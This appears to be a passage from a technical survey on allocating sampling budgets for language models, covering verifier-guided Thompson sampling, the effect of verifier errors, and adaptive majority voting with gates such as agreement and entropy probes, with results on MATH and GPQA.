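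With a verifier, a program can drop each problem as soon as an attempt passes and decide after every attempt which unsolved problem to try next. Without prior information about the problems, the best strategy is to take turns among the unsolved ones. Each failure lowers a problem's estimated pass rate, and problems with the same number of failures have the same estimate, so the best choice is always an unsolved problem with the fewest failures.

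Results from earlier runs can break this tie. Bae estimated the pass rates from a related model's past results on the same problems, then used Thompson sampling to choose among the unsolved ones. Thompson sampling draws a random pass rate for each problem from the range that the evidence so far makes plausible, and tries the problem with the highest draw. On 128 MATH problems, with an average of 16 attempts each, Pythia-1.4B solved 14% when it took the problems in turn and 27% when Thompson sampling used estimates from Pythia-6.9B. Two other ways of choosing the next problem did about as well, but none of the three helped without the earlier results.

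The gain from Thompson sampling depends on the quality of the estimates. When Bae added noise to them, the gain shrank steadily and disappeared once their rank correlation with the true pass rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Estimates that take less compute to produce mostly fell near or below that level. Statistical predictions from the problem text reached at most 0.23 on the hard problem sets. Judgements by strong language models reached only 0.36 to 0.40 for the Pythia models, probably because the problems strong models find difficult are a poor guide to where weak ones fail.

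Imperfect estimates can also do harm when a model solves most problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taking turns solved 91.0% of a set of MATH problems, 4.2 percentage points more than Thompson sampling with estimates from a 7B model. The few problems left were hard, and the estimates steered attempts away from them. Bae could mostly avoid the loss by blending the estimates with the assumption that all problems are alike.

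A verifier's mistakes nearly erase the gain. On MATH with Pythia-1.4B, the gain from Thompson sampling depended on the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepted:

| Wrong attempts accepted | Gain over taking turns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.1 points |
| 1% | 10.1 points |
| 2% | 6.7 points |
| 5% | 0.6 points |

Each false acceptance removes a problem from the pool with a wrong answer. If 5% of wrong attempts are accepted, more than half of the hopeless problems leave this way within 16 attempts. Even a program that takes turns among problems then soon stops spending attempts on them, so choosing problems better saves few additional attempts. Rejecting 20% of correct attempts, by contrast, left the gain from choosing better about the same or larger.

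These experiments replay stored attempts, mostly from small and old models. The method needs earlier results on the same problems, so it suits a developer who reruns a benchmark or trains repeatedly on one set of problems, but it does not help with a new question from a user.

### Dividing votes among problems

Without a verifier, more attempts help only if they change the result of the vote. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, the more common with probability θ, and an odd number k of votes have been planned. Two further votes raise the chance that the vote returns the more common answer by

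$$\binom{k}{(k+1)/2}\,[\theta(1-\theta)]^{(k+1)/2}\,(2\theta-1)$$

This is zero when the answers are tied and when one of them always appears. In terms of the margin D = 2θ − 1, it is largest at

$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k+2}}$$

Going from one vote to three therefore helps most when the margin is about 0.58, and going from 25 to 27 helps most when it is about 0.19. The pattern resembles the one for coverage, except that a difficult problem is now one with a close vote, so a problem on which the model repeats one wrong answer counts as easy.

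Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that the error of voting over a whole dataset falls with more attempts according to power laws. They also proved that a limited budget reduces error more when difficult questions get more of it. Their method, Blend-ASC, applies this by combining a stopping rule with a shared budget. Whether a question gets another attempt depends on how uncertain its vote is compared with the votes on the other questions (*Strategic Self-Consistency*, 2026). This keeps the total within the budget. When each question stops on its own, the total depends on how many stop early, so it can't be fixed in advance (*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, 2026).

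Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *PETS*, make agreement with an infinitely large vote the explicit goal. When all the questions are available at once, their program updates its estimate of each question's answer probabilities after every attempt and samples next where one more could improve that agreement most. When questions arrive one at a time, it works as follows:

1. Sample four answers to the new question.
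2. Assign the question to a difficulty group by how the four split, for example 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2.
3. Give it the number of attempts worked out for that group beforehand, using a set of training questions and the expected gain from each extra vote.

On GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-4B, the version of PETS that has all the questions at the start needed 2,780 attempts to match the result of a 64-vote poll on every question, while an equal split needed 11,013. This 75% saving depends on requiring a match on every question, because an equal split must then give each question as many votes as the question with the closest vote needs. When both used 2,780 attempts, PETS reached 69.7% accuracy and the equal split reached 68.9%. The version for questions that arrive one at a time saved up to 55% on GPQA, but it needed more attempts than an equal split in 5 of its 25 combinations of model and dataset.

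### Confident wrong answers

A gate is a simpler way to divide votes. It uses a few attempts to decide whether a problem gets the full vote. Bahuguna tested two gates on the GPQA Diamond questions for which voting often backfired. The agreement gate sampled eight answers and returned the most common one if it had at least 75% of the votes. Otherwise it took a vote over 64 answers. The table compares the agreement gate with votes of a fixed size.

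| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 64 votes on every question | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Accuracy, agreement gate | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| Accuracy, 32 votes on every question | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| Average attempts per question with the gate | 40.4 | 45.6 |

The gate matched the accuracy of 64 votes with 63% of the attempts for Qwen and 71% for Llama. None of the 22 settings that Bahuguna tried did meaningfully better than the fixed vote. Using the correct answers to choose the best number of votes for each question would have raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6%, although a check on separate samples suggested that two to four points of that figure came from fitting to chance.

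The gate cannot reach this higher score because agreement is a poor sign of correctness on these questions. When at least 75% of the 64 attempts agreed, the common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. When that answer is wrong, the gate stops early and returns it, as the full vote would have. Every stopping rule based on agreement has this problem, because a consistent mistake gets as many votes as a consistent correct answer. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* concludes that agreement can't replace calibration on problems with known answers.

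The entropy gate was meant to measure the model's uncertainty directly, by averaging it over every token in four sampled attempts. It assumed that a confident model needs no further votes. On the 151 held-out questions, it scored the same as a single attempt for Qwen (31.8%) and about the same as 64 votes for Llama (30.5%). Only one of the 602 tokens in an average attempt was the answer, so the averaged uncertainty mostly reflected how predictable the model's prose was.

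### What the probe costs

Estimating a problem's difficulty uses attempts that could have gone to a fixed vote. An eight-attempt gate uses 640 attempts on the 80 settled problems of the example benchmark, compared with 320 for Adaptive-Consistency and 80 for a single attempt at each. On GPQA, the agreement gate was more accurate than a fixed vote over 32 attempts, by 0.6 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama, but it used 26% and 43% more attempts. Bahuguna did not compare the gate with a fixed vote of the same average size, so it is unclear how much of this small advantage came from the gate rather than the extra votes.

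Even with a perfect verifier, a short probe can't distinguish a hard problem from one the model can't solve. Four attempts all fail 66% of the time when the success rate per attempt, p, is 0.1, 96% of the time when p is 0.01, and always when p is 0. A longer probe distinguishes them better, but any success during the probe already solves the problem.

Bae found that probing with a smaller model also did worse than taking turns. When the smaller model made 16 attempts per problem, counted against the same budget, the main model solved 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points fewer problems. The smaller model failed nearly every hard problem, so its attempts gave little information about which ones the main model could solve. The earlier results that raised the solved share from 14% to 27% came from the same kind of sampling, but Bae did not count those attempts against the budget because they had already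 been run.
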